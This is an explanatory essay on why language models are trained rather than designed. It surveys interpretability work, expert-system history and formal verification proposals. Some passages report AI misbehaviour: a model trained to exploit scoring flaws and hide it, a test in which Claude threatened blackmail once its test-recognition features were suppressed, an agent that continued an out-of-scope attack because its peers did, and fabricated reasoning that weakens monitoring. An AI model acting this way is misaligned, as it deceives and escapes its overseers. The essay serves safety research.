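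2. The training program feeds the model a piece of text, and the model gives a probability to every possible next word.
3. The program computes an error, which is larger the less probability the model gave to the word that really came next.
4. For every weight, it calculates how the error would change if that weight were slightly larger.
5. It moves every weight a little in the direction that reduces the error, then goes on to another piece of text.

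Suppose one weight is 0.50, and raising it by 0.01 would raise the error by 0.002. The error then rises by 0.2 per unit of weight. If the procedure moves each weight by a tenth of this rate, it lowers the weight by 0.02, to 0.48. A large model has billions of weights, which training adjusts again and again, and nobody decides what any of them is for. Developers later reward better answers to train the model to follow instructions and solve problems, but this also works by making small changes to the weights.

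| What the makers might want to know | Deep Blue | A language model |
|---|---|---|
| Which operations it carries out | They can read them in the code | They can read them from the architecture and the weights |
| What each part is for | They know, because someone wrote it for a reason | They know the general plan, but not the role of most weights |
| What goal its actions serve | Winning, by rules they wrote | They know what training rewarded, but the model may have learned something else |
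| What it will be able to do | Play chess | They find out many of its abilities by testing |
| Why it took a particular action | They can inspect the lines it searched and the scores it gave them | They have to investigate afterwards, and often learn only part of the answer |

In *Is ChatGPT "grown, not made"?*, the cognitive scientist Sean Trott describes a reviewer who thought people already more or less knew how language models work, and saw no need for Trott's research on how they interpret words in context. The reviewer was right in the sense that anyone who has the weights can work out what a model will do with a given input, just as a programmer could trace Deep Blue's code. But that person may not know which weights a particular behaviour depends on, or why a model that learned to predict words can also keep track of what a character in a story knows.

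Trott finds the word "grown" useful because a gardener also sets the conditions without controlling how the plant develops. But he thinks the metaphor leaves unclear what people fail to understand.

Alan Turing foresaw this situation in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). He wrote that the teacher of a learning machine will often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside", although the teacher may still be able to predict its behaviour to some extent. He contrasted this with ordinary computing, where a person tries to have a clear picture of the machine's state at every moment. Turing did not say that the ignorance had to last, and interpretability researchers try to reduce it by measuring what happens inside a trained network, proposing what some part does, and altering that part to see whether the behaviour changes as they expect.

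### A network that adds on a circle

One of the best-understood trained networks does simple addition. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a network of fewer than 250,000 weights to add pairs of numbers on a dial with 113 positions, labelled 0 to 112. On this dial 60 + 70 is 17, because the count starts again after 112. The training data contained 30% of the 12,769 possible sums. The network soon got all of those right but did badly on the rest, which suggests that it had memorised the answers. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, it rather suddenly began to get nearly all the others right.

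The researchers found that the network turns each number into an angle and adds the angles using identities from school trigonometry. It then scores each possible answer by how closely its angle matches the total. For numbers a and b and a possible answer c, the score is the cosine of 2πk(a + b − c)/113, where k is the number of full turns a pointer makes as the numbers run once round the dial. The score is highest, at 1, when c is the right answer.

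The network uses five main values of k: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. A single value would not clearly separate the right answer from some wrong ones. With k = 14, for example, eight steps along the dial turn the pointer through 112/113 of a circle, so an answer that is off by eight scores 0.998, while the right answer scores 1. With k = 35, the same wrong answer scores −0.99. If the five values counted equally, the right answer would score 5 in total and this wrong one about 1.4.

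This formula accounts for 95% of the variation in the scores the network gives to possible answers. Nanda and colleagues also tested it by altering the network. When they removed the five main values of k, the network did no better than chance, but when they removed all the others, it did slightly better than before.

Knowing the mechanism also let the researchers see that the circular method had been growing steadily before the network's sudden improvement, which the test results had not shown. The improvement came when training cleared away the memorised answers. A developer would like this kind of early warning about a new ability. But the researchers knew which values of k to track because they had studied the finished network, and a developer watching for an unknown ability would not have a finished network to study.

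Their claim to have fully reverse-engineered the network was too strong. In *Modular addition without black-boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) point out that researchers had described one layer's inputs and outputs without explaining how it turned one into the other. They studied a closely related network that adds numbers on a dial with 59 positions. They found that each neuron in the layer in effect computes the area of a narrow rectangle. Together the rectangles approximate the area under a curve, which is the trigonometric quantity the network needs.

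Yip and colleagues tested this explanation by using it to prove a limit on how far the layer's output could be from the exact area, without running the layer on every possible input. They measure an explanation by how much it reduces the work of verifying what a network does. By this standard, a complete list of inputs and outputs explains nothing, even if every entry is correct. Thompson's endgame tables are a list of this kind, and chess masters found no explanation in them.

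Their network also used a different method from the one in Nanda's main experiment. *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) had found that some networks average the two points on the circle instead of adding their angles. The average lies inside the circle, and its direction gives the sum. When the two points are on opposite sides of the circle, the average falls near the centre and its direction is hard to read, so the network needs other values of k to compensate. Two similar networks can therefore learn the same task in different ways, and someone who understands one cannot assume the other works the same way.

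The two networks' methods differ in detail but may share a principle at a more abstract level. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that both carry out an approximate form of the Chinese remainder theorem, a way to recover a number by combining partial information about it.

A network can also look messier than it is when researchers examine it with the wrong mathematics. On a dial, networks that learned multiplication seemed to use every value of k, with no simple pattern. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) found the pattern by rewriting the numbers as powers, which showed that the networks multiply by adding exponents on a circle. On a dial with seven positions, for example, 2 is the second power of 3 and 6 is the third. Adding the exponents gives the fifth power of 3, which is 5 on this dial, the same as 2 × 6.

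Park concludes that researchers could decode the addition network only because they recognised this branch of mathematics. A network may look inscrutable partly because the person studying it lacks the relevant knowledge. But these tasks have exact mathematical solutions, and some parts of a language model may not contain one.

### Following a language model's steps

A neuron in a language model often responds to many unrelated things, apparently because the model represents more concepts than it has neurons. In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues tried to get around this by training a second network to imitate parts of the model. This second network uses millions of "features", only a few of which are active at a time. Researchers label a feature by reading texts that activate it, so a feature that responds to mentions of Texas gets the label "Texas". For a given input,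 they can then graph which features strengthened or weakened others on the way to the answer.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues applied this method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model Anthropic had released the year before. They asked it to complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph suggested that features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to produce "Austin". To test this, the researchers suppressed the Texas features in the original model and activated California features, and the model answered "Sacramento".

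The graph also contained a direct path from Dallas to Austin, so the model was reasoning in two steps and using a shortcut at the same time. An explanation that mentioned only the two steps would be incomplete, even though the experiment supports it.

The researchers also found evidence of planning. Given a line of verse ending in "grab it", the model activated features for "rabbit" and "habit" before it began the next line, which ended in "rabbit". When they suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a different line ending in "habit". They found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. In the others, the model may not have planned, or the imitation may have failed to capture the plan.

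The share of a model's behaviour that the method explains depends on how it is measured. Ameisen and colleagues studied two models. Their largest imitation of the smaller one picked the same next word as the original on 50% of a varied set of prompts, chosen so that the original was right but not very confident. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even for those prompts, they say, the published findings cover only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

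An imitation can reach the same answer as the original model in a different way, so matching answers are weak evidence that the two work alike. Ameisen and colleagues made matching changes to the original and to a corrected version of the imitation. The effects were reasonably similar one layer later, but the differences grew considerably over further layers. This is why experiments on the original model, like the one that produced "Sacramento", are stronger evidence than the graphs.

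The method also leaves out how a model selects which earlier words to use. If a passage mentions Aunt Sally and later stops at "Aunt", a model will predict "Sally". The graph shows that the earlier "Sally" led to the prediction, but not that the model selected that word because it came after "Aunt". Ameisen and colleagues found many cases in which this gap made their graphs essentially useless.

A harder test is to look for something that other people have hidden. Lindsey and colleagues studied a model that other members of their group had trained to exploit known flaws in the program that scored its answers, and to conceal this. One of the flaws was that the program supposedly gave higher scores to poems that end with a verse about the poem itself. The researchers found a feature connected with these flaws that was active in all 100 conversations they tried, but in only one of the 100 texts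 when they removed the conversational format. Suppressing this and related features cut the probability that the model would begin such a verse from about 48% to 12%. The researchers could confirm the finding because they knew how the model had been trained, but this also meant they knew what to search for, which investigators of an ordinary model would not.

### Words a model is disposed to use

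In July 2026 Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic described another way to look inside a model, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. For each word in a model's vocabulary, they calculated the pattern of internal activity that, on average across 1,000 texts, makes the model more likely to produce that word later. They could then list the words whose patterns are active at any moment, including words the model never writes. They call the method the Jacobian lens, after the mathematical object it uses, and the activity it picks out the J-space.

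When a model completes "the number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens shows "spider", although that word is in neither the question nor the answer. When the researchers swapped the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. On 50 questions that require such an unstated step, similar swaps produced the predicted new answer 70% of the time in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, and 54% in the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

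The J-space accounts for at most a tenth of the variation in the model's activity, so Gurnee and colleagues had to show that it matters more than the rest. They used a separate method to find the pattern for each unstated idea, then split it into a part inside the J-space and a much larger remainder. Swapping the smaller part changed the answer as predicted on 61% of 90 questions. Swapping the remainder changed it as predicted on 28%, and on only 6% when they also kept the J-space from changing in response. This is good evidence that answers to such questions depend on the small part that the lens can read.

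Other tasks do not depend on the J-space. The researchers gave a model a passage in Spanish and replaced its pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French". When asked to name a famous author who wrote in the passage's language, the model changed its answer from Gabriel García Márquez to Victor Hugo, but when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) reports that removing the J-space's most active contents throughout a text cost the model nearly all its ability to reason in several steps, but it could still produce fluent language and find facts in a passage.

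The researchers call the J-space a "workspace" after a theory of the human brain in which a small amount of information becomes available to many mental processes at once. According to Anthropic, the J-space emerged during training without anyone designing it. The company does not claim that the comparison shows whether Claude is conscious. Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on a model whose weights are public, so people outside Anthropic can try the method, but they cannot repeat the main experiments without access to Claude's internals.

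In a staged test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 acted as an email assistant and learned that an executive who planned to shut it down was having an affair. The model never resorted to blackmail. But as it read the emails, the lens showed "fake" and "fictional", a possible sign, not visible in its behaviour, that it recognised the test. When the researchers suppressed the patterns connected with recognising a test, the model sometimes did threaten blackmail. The result is not conclusive, because suppressing those patterns puts the model in a state it would not normally be in, but it gives the makers a reason to doubt that good behaviour in such tests will carry over to real use.

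An idea's absence from the lens's readings is much weaker evidence than its presence. In another experiment, the model continued a passage and broke its lines at about the right width, so it must have been tracking their length. The lens showed no numbers during this task, but it did show them when the question called for the count. Developers have good reason to investigate if they see "secretly" or "fraud" in the lens, but they cannot conclude that nothing is wrong just because they see nothing alarming. The lens also has trouble with ideas that need more than one word, and its readings from roughly the first third of the model are mostly unintelligible.

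### Disagreement about how far this can go

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) that people must learn to understand AI models before they become overwhelmingly powerful. He called our present ignorance of how the models work "essentially unprecedented in the history of technology" (quoted in velocityeleven, *Tracing Thought in Language Models*). This slightly overstates the case, since farmers and drug makers also long relied on things they did not understand. Amodei hoped that by 2027 interpretability would reliably detect most problems in a model.

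In 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team stopped treating complete reverse engineering as its main aim and turned to the more limited goal of solving specific safety problems with whatever method worked best. Neel Nanda, who had led the work on the addition network, was by then the head of the team. One reason for the change was that the team had tried to detect harmful requests with features broadly similar to those used in circuit tracing, and a simpler detector trained directly on examples did better. The company still works on looking inside models, and that December it released a set of tools for doing so that Axios describes as the largest open set so far.

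In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott doubt that anyone can compress a huge model into an explanation that a person can grasp. They compare the attempt to forecasting the weather by following individual molecules, and would rather study large-scale patterns in a model's activity and learn to control those. According to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, such compression might fail because a model can produce one kind of behaviour through machinery in a thousand different places, so there may be no short and complete description of how it does so.

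These positions conflict less than they seem to, because people want explanations for different purposes. A developer who wants to know why a model gave a strange answer may need to understand only one part of the mechanism. DeepMind's more modest aims make sense for this kind of work, and the results on Dallas and spiders show that researchers can sometimes find the part they need in a large model.

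A developer who wants to be sure that a model will never sabotage its owners needs to explain much more of it, since the cause could lie in any part she has not explained. Yip and colleagues make this point about the layers that earlier researchers had not examined, which could produce behaviour that an explanation does not cover. Explaining a quarter of a model's answers is an achievement, but it does not rule out a dangerous response among the rest. Nobody has shown that such assurance is impossible for a trained model. At present, the evidence better supports the critics' doubts about complete explanations than their doubts about useful ones.

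### Using AI to explain AI

The largest imitation of Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features. Labelling them at one minute each would take a person 500,000 hours, or about 250 years of full-time work, so researchers get AI to help.

In 2023 OpenAI had its model GPT-4 write a short description of what activates each of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, an older language model. To test each description, the researchers had GPT-4 use it to predict how active the neuron would be on each word of a text, then compared the predictions with the neuron's real activity. Just over 1,000 descriptions, about one in 300, scored at least 0.8, where 1 is a perfect match. Ameisen and colleagues also use a language model to score how interpretable their features are, but they say they still rely heavily on their own judgement.

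Testing descriptions this way protects against an explainer that writes plausible nonsense, because false descriptions usually lead to bad predictions. But it can miss rare exceptions. Suppose a feature is active on 10,000 passages, of which 9,990 are about law and ten contain a phrase that makes the model insert a flaw into a program. The description "legal language" fits 99.9% of the passages and would score very well, but it omits the phrase that triggers the flaw, which is what the developer needed to know about.

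AI agents can do research as well as labelling, and in August 2026 Anthropic published a paper on these automated researchers. If one agent chooses the experiment, runs it and writes the report, a person who reads only the report has no independent evidence that the result is right.

The investigators of the Hugging Face attack, who used AI agents that were often unreliable, faced a similar difficulty. Axios reports that one attacking agent wrote in its reasoning, which was part of the evidence, that the attack was outside the intended scope of its task, that the task was impossible and that its peers were attacking anyway. The agent concluded that they should continue. If an AI assistant finds a passage like this, a person can look it up in the records in a minute. But if the assistant reports that no other agent wrote anything similar, the person has no passage to look up and has to rely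 on how thoroughly the assistant searched.

Investigators can measure this thoroughness by secretly adding made-up incidents to the records. If they add 50 and the assistant finds 45, they have some reason to think it misses about one in ten incidents of that kind, though real ones may be harder to spot. They could also ask a second assistant to repeat the search, but two models trained on much the same text may overlook the same things, just as the same trap worked against several Go programs.

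Asking a model to explain itself is no substitute for such tests. In one case, Lindsey and colleagues found that a model had worked backwards from the answer it was going to give, inventing an intermediate result that would lead there, though what it wrote looked like an ordinary calculation. In September 2026 OpenAI reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra had become less useful for monitoring the model. Axios reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that tests for hidden misbehaviour, wrote the same month that auditing models was "starting to get really hard" and would need new techniques, such as ones based on interpretability.

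People have good reason to trust an AI's explanation when it passes a test that the AI could not have rigged. The explanation might correctly predict what happens when researchers alter part of the model, as with Texas and California, or it might come with a proof. A guarantee like the one Yip and colleagues derived for their small network would be just as good if an unreliable AI had thought of the explanation. But they derived it for a single layer of a network that adds numbers on a dial, where they could say exactly what the layer should compute. Nobody can yet say that for most of what a language model does, so there is no precise statement to prove.

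## Whether a highly intelligent AI could be designed rather than grown

To design a highly intelligent AI, a person would first have to know much of what nobody can yet explain about language models. Whether people could learn this depends on the nature of intelligence. It may rest on principles that people can discover and write down, or it may consist of an enormous amount of particular knowledge with no short description. In the second case, a designer would have little to learn except how to collect that knowledge.

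Yudkowsky and Soares think there are such principles. On the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* they give four reasons:

- Claims that science could never explain something have a very poor record.
- Intelligence shows regularities, which suggests that there is something general to learn.
- Much that people don't yet know about human minds looks learnable.
- Researchers have already worked out some of the principles.

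### Testing the four reasons

As late as 1903, the physicist Lord Kelvin wrote that biologists were coming to accept a "vital principle" beyond gravitational, chemical and physical forces. Biologists later explained heredity and metabolism without such a principle. Yudkowsky and Soares think that expecting scientists to explain intelligence sounds less arrogant than claiming they will know little more about it in a million years than people did in 2025.

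The record of people wrongly calling a mystery unsolvable is weaker evidence than it looks, because such a claim can be proved wrong only after somebody solves the mystery. Biology also shows how much work can remain once people know the principle. The vitalists were wrong about life, but in 2016 biologists still could not design a cell from first principles. That year, researchers at the J. Craig Venter Institute made a bacterium with a smaller genome than that of any natural cell that can reproduce by itself. They did not know what 149 of its 473 genes did, and they had arrived at the genome largely by removing genes and seeing which bacteria survived.

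Yudkowsky and Soares base their argument from regularity on a comparison with fire. People could learn the principle of fire, though not the path of every ember, because the same process happens in every log. Last week's winning lottery numbers, by contrast, came up once and follow no general principle. Intelligence is regular like fire, since it appears in every human and the same kind of brain can solve very different problems. If each skill worked on its own principle, people would have needed to grow a special brain area before they could build a nuclear reactor.

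This is good evidence that human brains share some general process. The size of the human genome puts a rough limit on how much of that process is inborn. The genome has about three billion letters of four kinds, or about 750 megabytes, and this has to include the instructions for the rest of the body as well as whatever the genes contribute to a baby's brain. But a short description can be useless to a person, as chess masters found with Thompson's endgame tables. The shared process may also lie entirely in how brains learn. A designer who knew that process could build a machine that learns, but might know almost nothing about what it had learned.

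The comparison with fire also makes the designer's task look easier than it is. A fireguard with two-millimetre holes stops every larger ember, so nobody has to predict where the embers will fly. An engineer would like a similar barrier against the details of an AI that she cannot predict, but an AI that searches for plans may find a gap in the barrier, which embers do not look for.

As an example of what people have yet to learn about minds, Yudkowsky and Soares cite people with amnesia who tell a nurse the same joke, word for word, on different occasions. They infer that a stable calculation in the brain produces the joke, and that someone could in principle learn how it works. Repetition alone is weak evidence for this, because a program that scrambles passwords also turns the same password into the same code every time, although its designers took care to leave no visible pattern. But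 the program's output changes completely if one letter of the password changes, while the patient tells the same joke despite small changes in the room and in their mood. Most details of the brain's state must therefore make no difference to the joke, so an explanation can omit them. The remaining details could still be too many for a person to follow.

The progress already made is the most useful of the four reasons, because it gives a designer something to work with. Suppose someone switches on an electric current and a nearby compass needle turns. One theory is that a witch did it, and another is Maxwell's equations, which describe electricity and magnetism. A witch could turn the needle in any direction, so the witch theory gives each of 360 directions a probability of 1/360. If the equations gave the observed direction a probability of 90%, the observation would favour them by 324 to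 1, which statisticians call the likelihood ratio.

The Solomonoff prior defines simplicity exactly. It treats each theory as a computer program and halves the theory's starting weight for every extra binary digit in the program. A theory whose program is ten digits longer than a rival's starts with 1/1,024 of the rival's weight, so the evidence must favour it by more than 1,024 to 1 for it to overtake the rival. "A witch did it" is a short sentence, but a program for it would have to spell out a mind with wishes and powers, which would make it much longer than a program for Maxwell's equations.

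Yudkowsky and Soares call such questions solved, which is fair if they are about what ideal reasoning would be. People can understand both the Solomonoff prior and Legg's very general predictors, but no computer can apply the prior in full, and the predictors would be useless in practice. A designer needs to know how to reason well with limited time and memory, and people have good answers only for parts of that problem, such as searching for a chess move. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that ChatGPT may remain hard to understand even after decades of study. They argue only that its messiness does not show that every intelligent mind must be messy.

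### What happened when people built AI by hand

In the 1970s, researchers at Stanford University built MYCIN, an expert system that recommended treatments for serious infections. Expert systems draw conclusions from rules that people obtain from specialists. MYCIN had about 500 rules, and a doctor who wanted to know why it asked a question could make it display the rule it was using. In one evaluation, judges rated 65% of its recommendations for meningitis acceptable, while no Stanford specialist in the comparison scored above 62.5%.

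MYCIN shows that a hand-built program can match experts and remain understandable, at least in a narrow field. Larger expert systems were harder to manage. The computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation used one called XCON to work out which components each customer's order needed. By the late 1980s it had more than 6,000 rules, and its maintainers had to change about half of them every year as the products changed. A new rule could also interfere with old ones in ways its author had not foreseen.

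Douglas Lenat attempted something far broader with Cyc, which he began in 1984. He wanted to write down the common sense people rely on without stating, such as that a person cannot be in two places at once. In 1986 he estimated that this would take 250,000 rules and 350 person-years of work. By his death in 2023, Cyc contained tens of millions of statements and still had nothing like a person's common sense. In a well-known early example, it processed a story about a man named Fred shaving with an electric razor. Cyc had a rule that people have no electrical parts, and it treated the razor as part of Fred, so it generated a query about whether Fred was still a person while he shaved.

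The computer scientist Rich Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, argues that such projects fail because researchers build in what they know. This helps at first, but then progress stalls, and a more general method overtakes them by using computing power that has become available in the meantime. He names search and learning as the two methods that can make use of ever more computation. In a speech recognition contest in the 1970s, programs with built-in knowledge of words and the human vocal tract lost to statistical programs that had less built-in knowledge and did more computation. Chess, Go and computer vision followed much the same course.

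The history only partly fits Sutton's account. Deep Blue won by search, as he says, but it also used thousands of patterns that people had written. Later chess programs fit his account better. Stockfish, one of the strongest, adopted a small neural network in 2020 to judge positions, and its developers later removed the handwritten rules for judging them. In vision, Sutton notes that modern networks keep convolution, which means applying the same small detector everywhere in an image. A detector for a patch of three by three points needs nine weights, while learning a separate one for each of a million positions would take nine million. People designed networks to reuse the detector because they knew that an edge looks much the same wherever it appears.

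Sutton's lesson is about which methods perform best, and people may not understand those methods. But he also claims that the contents of minds are "irredeemably complex". He wants researchers to build in only the "meta-methods" that discover such contents. These can be quite simple. The five steps that train a language model fit on a page, although they produce a model with billions of weights. On this view, there may be a principle of intelligence that people can learn, but they would learn little from it about what any particular intelligent system knows or does.

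However, designers might not need to write down everything an AI knows. They might choose how it stores what it learns, how it draws conclusions and what it aims at, and leave it to learn the facts, much as a librarian can design a catalogue and know where every book belongs without having read most of them. The record of hand-built AI hardly tests this idea, because Lenat tried to write the facts as well as design the structure. The makers of language models leave nearly all of both to training. Nobody has yet shown that a system with a designed structure could match a fully grown one.

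### Large designed systems and separable parts

People can also lose track of things they designed. In 2025 the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet, passed 40 million lines of code. Reading it at one line a second, eight hours a day, would take almost four years, and by then thousands of programmers would have changed it. No one holds the whole kernel in mind, but programmers find and repair its faults every week.

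Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the founders of AI, explained how this is possible in *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962). He imagined a building with thick, insulated walls between its rooms and thin partitions dividing each room into cubicles. The cubicles in a room soon reach the same temperature, but differences between rooms last much longer. Someone forecasting tomorrow's temperatures can therefore ignore the cubicles and use one average for each room. Simon called a system like this nearly decomposable, because its parts affect one another strongly within a group and only weakly between groups.

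Grouping a system's parts can greatly reduce the number of interactions a person must consider to understand it. If any two of 1,000 parts can affect each other, there are 499,500 pairs to consider. If a designer instead arranges the parts in 100 groups of ten, and each group interacts with the others only as a whole, there are 45 pairs of parts within each group and 4,950 pairs of groups, or 9,450 pairs in all. An engineer repairing one group has to consider only the 45 pairs inside it and its interactions with the 99 other groups.

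This works only if the parts stay separate. In 2014 programmers discovered a bug called Heartbleed in OpenSSL, software that many websites used for encryption. One small routine sent back the text a visitor supplied without checking its length. A visitor could supply one word, claim that it was 64,000 characters long, and receive whatever lay next to it in the computer's memory, sometimes including passwords. To rule out such leaks in a small operating-system kernel called seL4, researchers proved that its code did what they had specified. The proof took about 20 person-years for fewer than 10,000 lines of code.

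Ordinary training does not particularly favour networks with separate parts. Two unrelated jobs can end up sharing a neuron if that lowers the error. Simon thought that complex systems that evolve would tend to have separable parts, because stable parts survive while the whole is still forming. Brains and trained networks do show some division of labour, but researchers have to find the divisions, whereas the designer of a system chooses them.

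### Stopping to build the science first

Proposals for building more intelligent AI differ mainly in what people should understand and when. Yudkowsky and Soares want understanding to come first, so they would stop the race to superintelligence and leave its design to a later generation with a mature science.

A halt makes most sense if one failure could prevent another attempt. It would also remove the pressure of competition. In Sutton's history, researchers who used human knowledge lost because rivals with more computing power overtook them. Without such rivals, a slow method that people can understand might do well enough.

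The main difficulty is that every group able to build such a system would have to stop until the science was good enough. That could take decades, and there is no agreed test for when the science would be good enough. A better theory of intelligence might also make the halt harder to enforce, since it could let smaller groups build dangerous systems with fewer computers.

Yudkowsky and Soares say humanity is nowhere near having the science. In January 2026 David Dalrymple, who then directed a British government-funded research programme on safe AI, thought it would probably not arrive in time. According to Mint's *‘We will be outcompeted’*, he blamed economic pressure and said the next best thing was to "control and mitigate the downsides". His forecast assumes that companies keep competing, so it is as much an argument for a halt as it is an argument against relying on a halt.

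### Growing systems and studying them afterwards

AI companies mostly grow a system first, then test it and try to find out how it works. This lets them study an existing machine instead of guessing at the findings of a future science. Engineers in other fields have often learned this way. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) reports that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and that better theory later cut the failure rate to below 0.4% per decade.

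Bridge builders, like boilermakers, could try again after a failure, but the makers of a very capable AI may not be able to. They may also stop looking for faults too early. OpenAI and others examined ChatGPT for months before its release, but users found ways around its safeguards within a day of it coming out. Dalrymple and colleagues add that someone could give a network a trigger that is practically impossible to detect without knowing what it is. By late 2026, researchers could explain parts of large models well enough to change an answer predictably, but most of what the models do remained unexplained.

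### Training networks that people can read

Some researchers at OpenAI have tried to make networks easier to understand by changing how they are trained. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small language models on Python code. After each training step they set all but the largest weights to zero, leaving only about one in 1,000 in the sparsest models. With so few connections, a network cannot easily spread a concept across many neurons, so a few parts of it tend to handle each task.

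To see whether this worked, the researchers chose 20 simple tasks and removed as much of the network as they could while it still did each one. The circuits that remained were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model that predicted text equally well. When the researchers disabled only the circuit for a task, the model did badly at that task, so the rest of the network could not make up for the loss.

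One circuit decides whether a piece of quoted text should end with a single or a double quotation mark. It works like this:

1. One neuron responds to any opening quotation mark.
2. Another gives a positive signal for a double mark and a negative signal for a single one.
3. At the end of the text, the model uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark.
4. It copies the second neuron's signal from that place, which tells it which mark to write.

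The full circuit has nine connections, few enough for a person to check each one.

A more complicated circuit was more informative, because it let Gao and colleagues predict when the model would fail. In Python, a list inside another list ends with two closing brackets instead of one. The model estimates how deeply a list is nested by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the text so far. Suppose it writes two closing brackets when the average is above 0.07. Two opening brackets in 20 symbols give an average of 0.1, so the model gets the answer right. In a list of 80 symbols the average falls to 0.025, so it would wrongly write only one. Gao and colleagues tried longer lists and found that the model did make this mistake. They could also make it write two closing brackets when one was correct, by putting stray brackets in a comment before the list.

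Ordinary models of similar ability made the long-list mistake too. So the researchers had used their understanding of an interpretable network to predict a failure in conditions they had not tested, and the prediction also held for networks they could not interpret. KataGo's makers lacked this kind of knowledge when an attacker began to build rings.

The main difficulty with the method is that a sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as an ordinary model of the same ability. If an ordinary model cost $100 million to train, a sparse equivalent would cost $10 billion to $100 billion, and it would also cost far more to run. Gao and colleagues say such models are unlikely ever to match the most capable ones. They also found it hard to keep the circuits understandable in models with more than tens of millions of nonzero weights, and they acknowledge that more capable models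 may do complex tasks in ways that "fundamentally defy simple description".

They would like to build understandable models as capable as GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, to learn what to look for in larger ones. In an early experiment, they trained a sparse model together with translators that convert its internal activity into that of an ordinary model. They then changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change into the ordinary model's activity. This made the ordinary model much more likely to write the other type.

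A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (July 2026), reports that many of the nonzero weights in sparse models can be explained individually, unlike those in ordinary models. A single weight can take part in several circuits, so explaining what it does in one task is usually not enough. The study strengthens the case that sparse models are legible, but it does not reduce the compute they require.

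### Proving a system safe without understanding it

Dalrymple and colleagues hope to get strong guarantees about an AI that nobody understands. Their approach surrounds it with three things that people can examine. Suppose an AI controls an insulin pump for a person with diabetes:

- The *specification* states what is acceptable, for example that the patient's blood sugar must never fall below a certain level.
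- The *world model* describes what the AI's actions will lead to, here how insulin, food and exercise change blood sugar.
- The *verifier* checks a proof that, if the world model is right, the AI's doses will meet the specification.

If the proof is valid, it does not matter how the AI chooses the doses or who trained it. Its makers need to predict only that every dose will be safe. Rice's theorem need not stop them, because they can reject any system that lacks a proof. A supporter of the approach, replying to *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, an essay that criticizes it, stresses that engineers must design systems that *can* be proved safe.

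The specification for the pump is harder to write than it looks. An AI could satisfy it by never giving any insulin, which would leave the patient dangerously ill from high blood sugar, so the specification also needs an upper limit on blood sugar. Engineers already write specifications for aircraft controls and collision avoidance. But Dalrymple and colleagues admit that nobody knows how to write one for a chatbot that must never give harmful advice, because whether advice does harm depends on countless facts about the world, and people disagree about what counts as harm. Their ranking of possible specifications runs from the intuitions of human judges to a complete statement of everything people want in every situation, which nobody is close to writing.

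The strength of the proof's guarantee depends on how accurate the world model is. Suppose the pump chooses a dose every five minutes, or 105,120 times a year, and the model has at most a one in a million chance of being wrong at each step. Even a perfect proof then guarantees only about a 90% chance that the pump will meet its specification all year. Guaranteeing 99.9% would require an error chance of about one in 100 million at each step.

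Dalrymple and colleagues would prefer a world model that experts have fully audited, or one proved consistent with the laws of physics. Physics alone would not be enough, since whether a molecule is poisonous depends on what human cells contain. They also don't expect a model of human behaviour to be both accurate and easy to understand. They suggest that it should instead allow for a range of behaviour, and that the proof should cover every case. The pump's model could allow for the patient eating nothing or a large meal at any hour. This keeps the model readable, but a system that has to be safe whatever people do may be able to do very little.

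Critics object that the world is too complicated for such models. *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* points out that the proposal goes far beyond the calculations engineers use for buildings and bridges. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that an AI able to carry out dangerous plans reliably would need a predictable world, so an accurate enough model must be possible. This does not follow, since an AI could succeed by watching what happens and correcting its plan. Even if it had an accurate model, people might be unable to read it. A better reply from Dalrymple and colleagues is that every way of making AI safe relies on assumptions about the world, and a written model lets people see those assumptions.

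The verifier requires the least human understanding of the three. A few hundred lines of code can check the proof, and people need to understand that code but not the proof or the AI. They also have to understand the specification and the world model, for the same reason they have to read the definitions in a Lean proof.

### From a gatekeeper to proofs about software

Dalrymple tried to put the idea into practice at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which the British government funds. He originally meant his programme, Safeguarded AI, to demonstrate the whole approach and build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper" that checks such proofs. He cancelled the part that would have trained specialised AI systems for the work because general models were improving so fast that he expected them to acquire the skills anyway, as he explains in ARIA's *AI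 progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025).

Nora Ammann, who has since taken over as director, described the new plan in *Safeguarded AI* in May 2026. The programme has moved £18 million from training AI to building tools that let AI agents write and check proofs, which it will apply first to cybersecurity. Ammann says that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The proposal has therefore narrowed from proving that powerful AI is safe to using AI to prove the safety of other things. The US defence research agency DARPA started a related programme in February 2026. Daigle (2026) reports in *AI assurance the aim of new DARPA program* that it aims to combine trained networks with automated logical reasoning from the start, instead of adding the logic to a finished language model.

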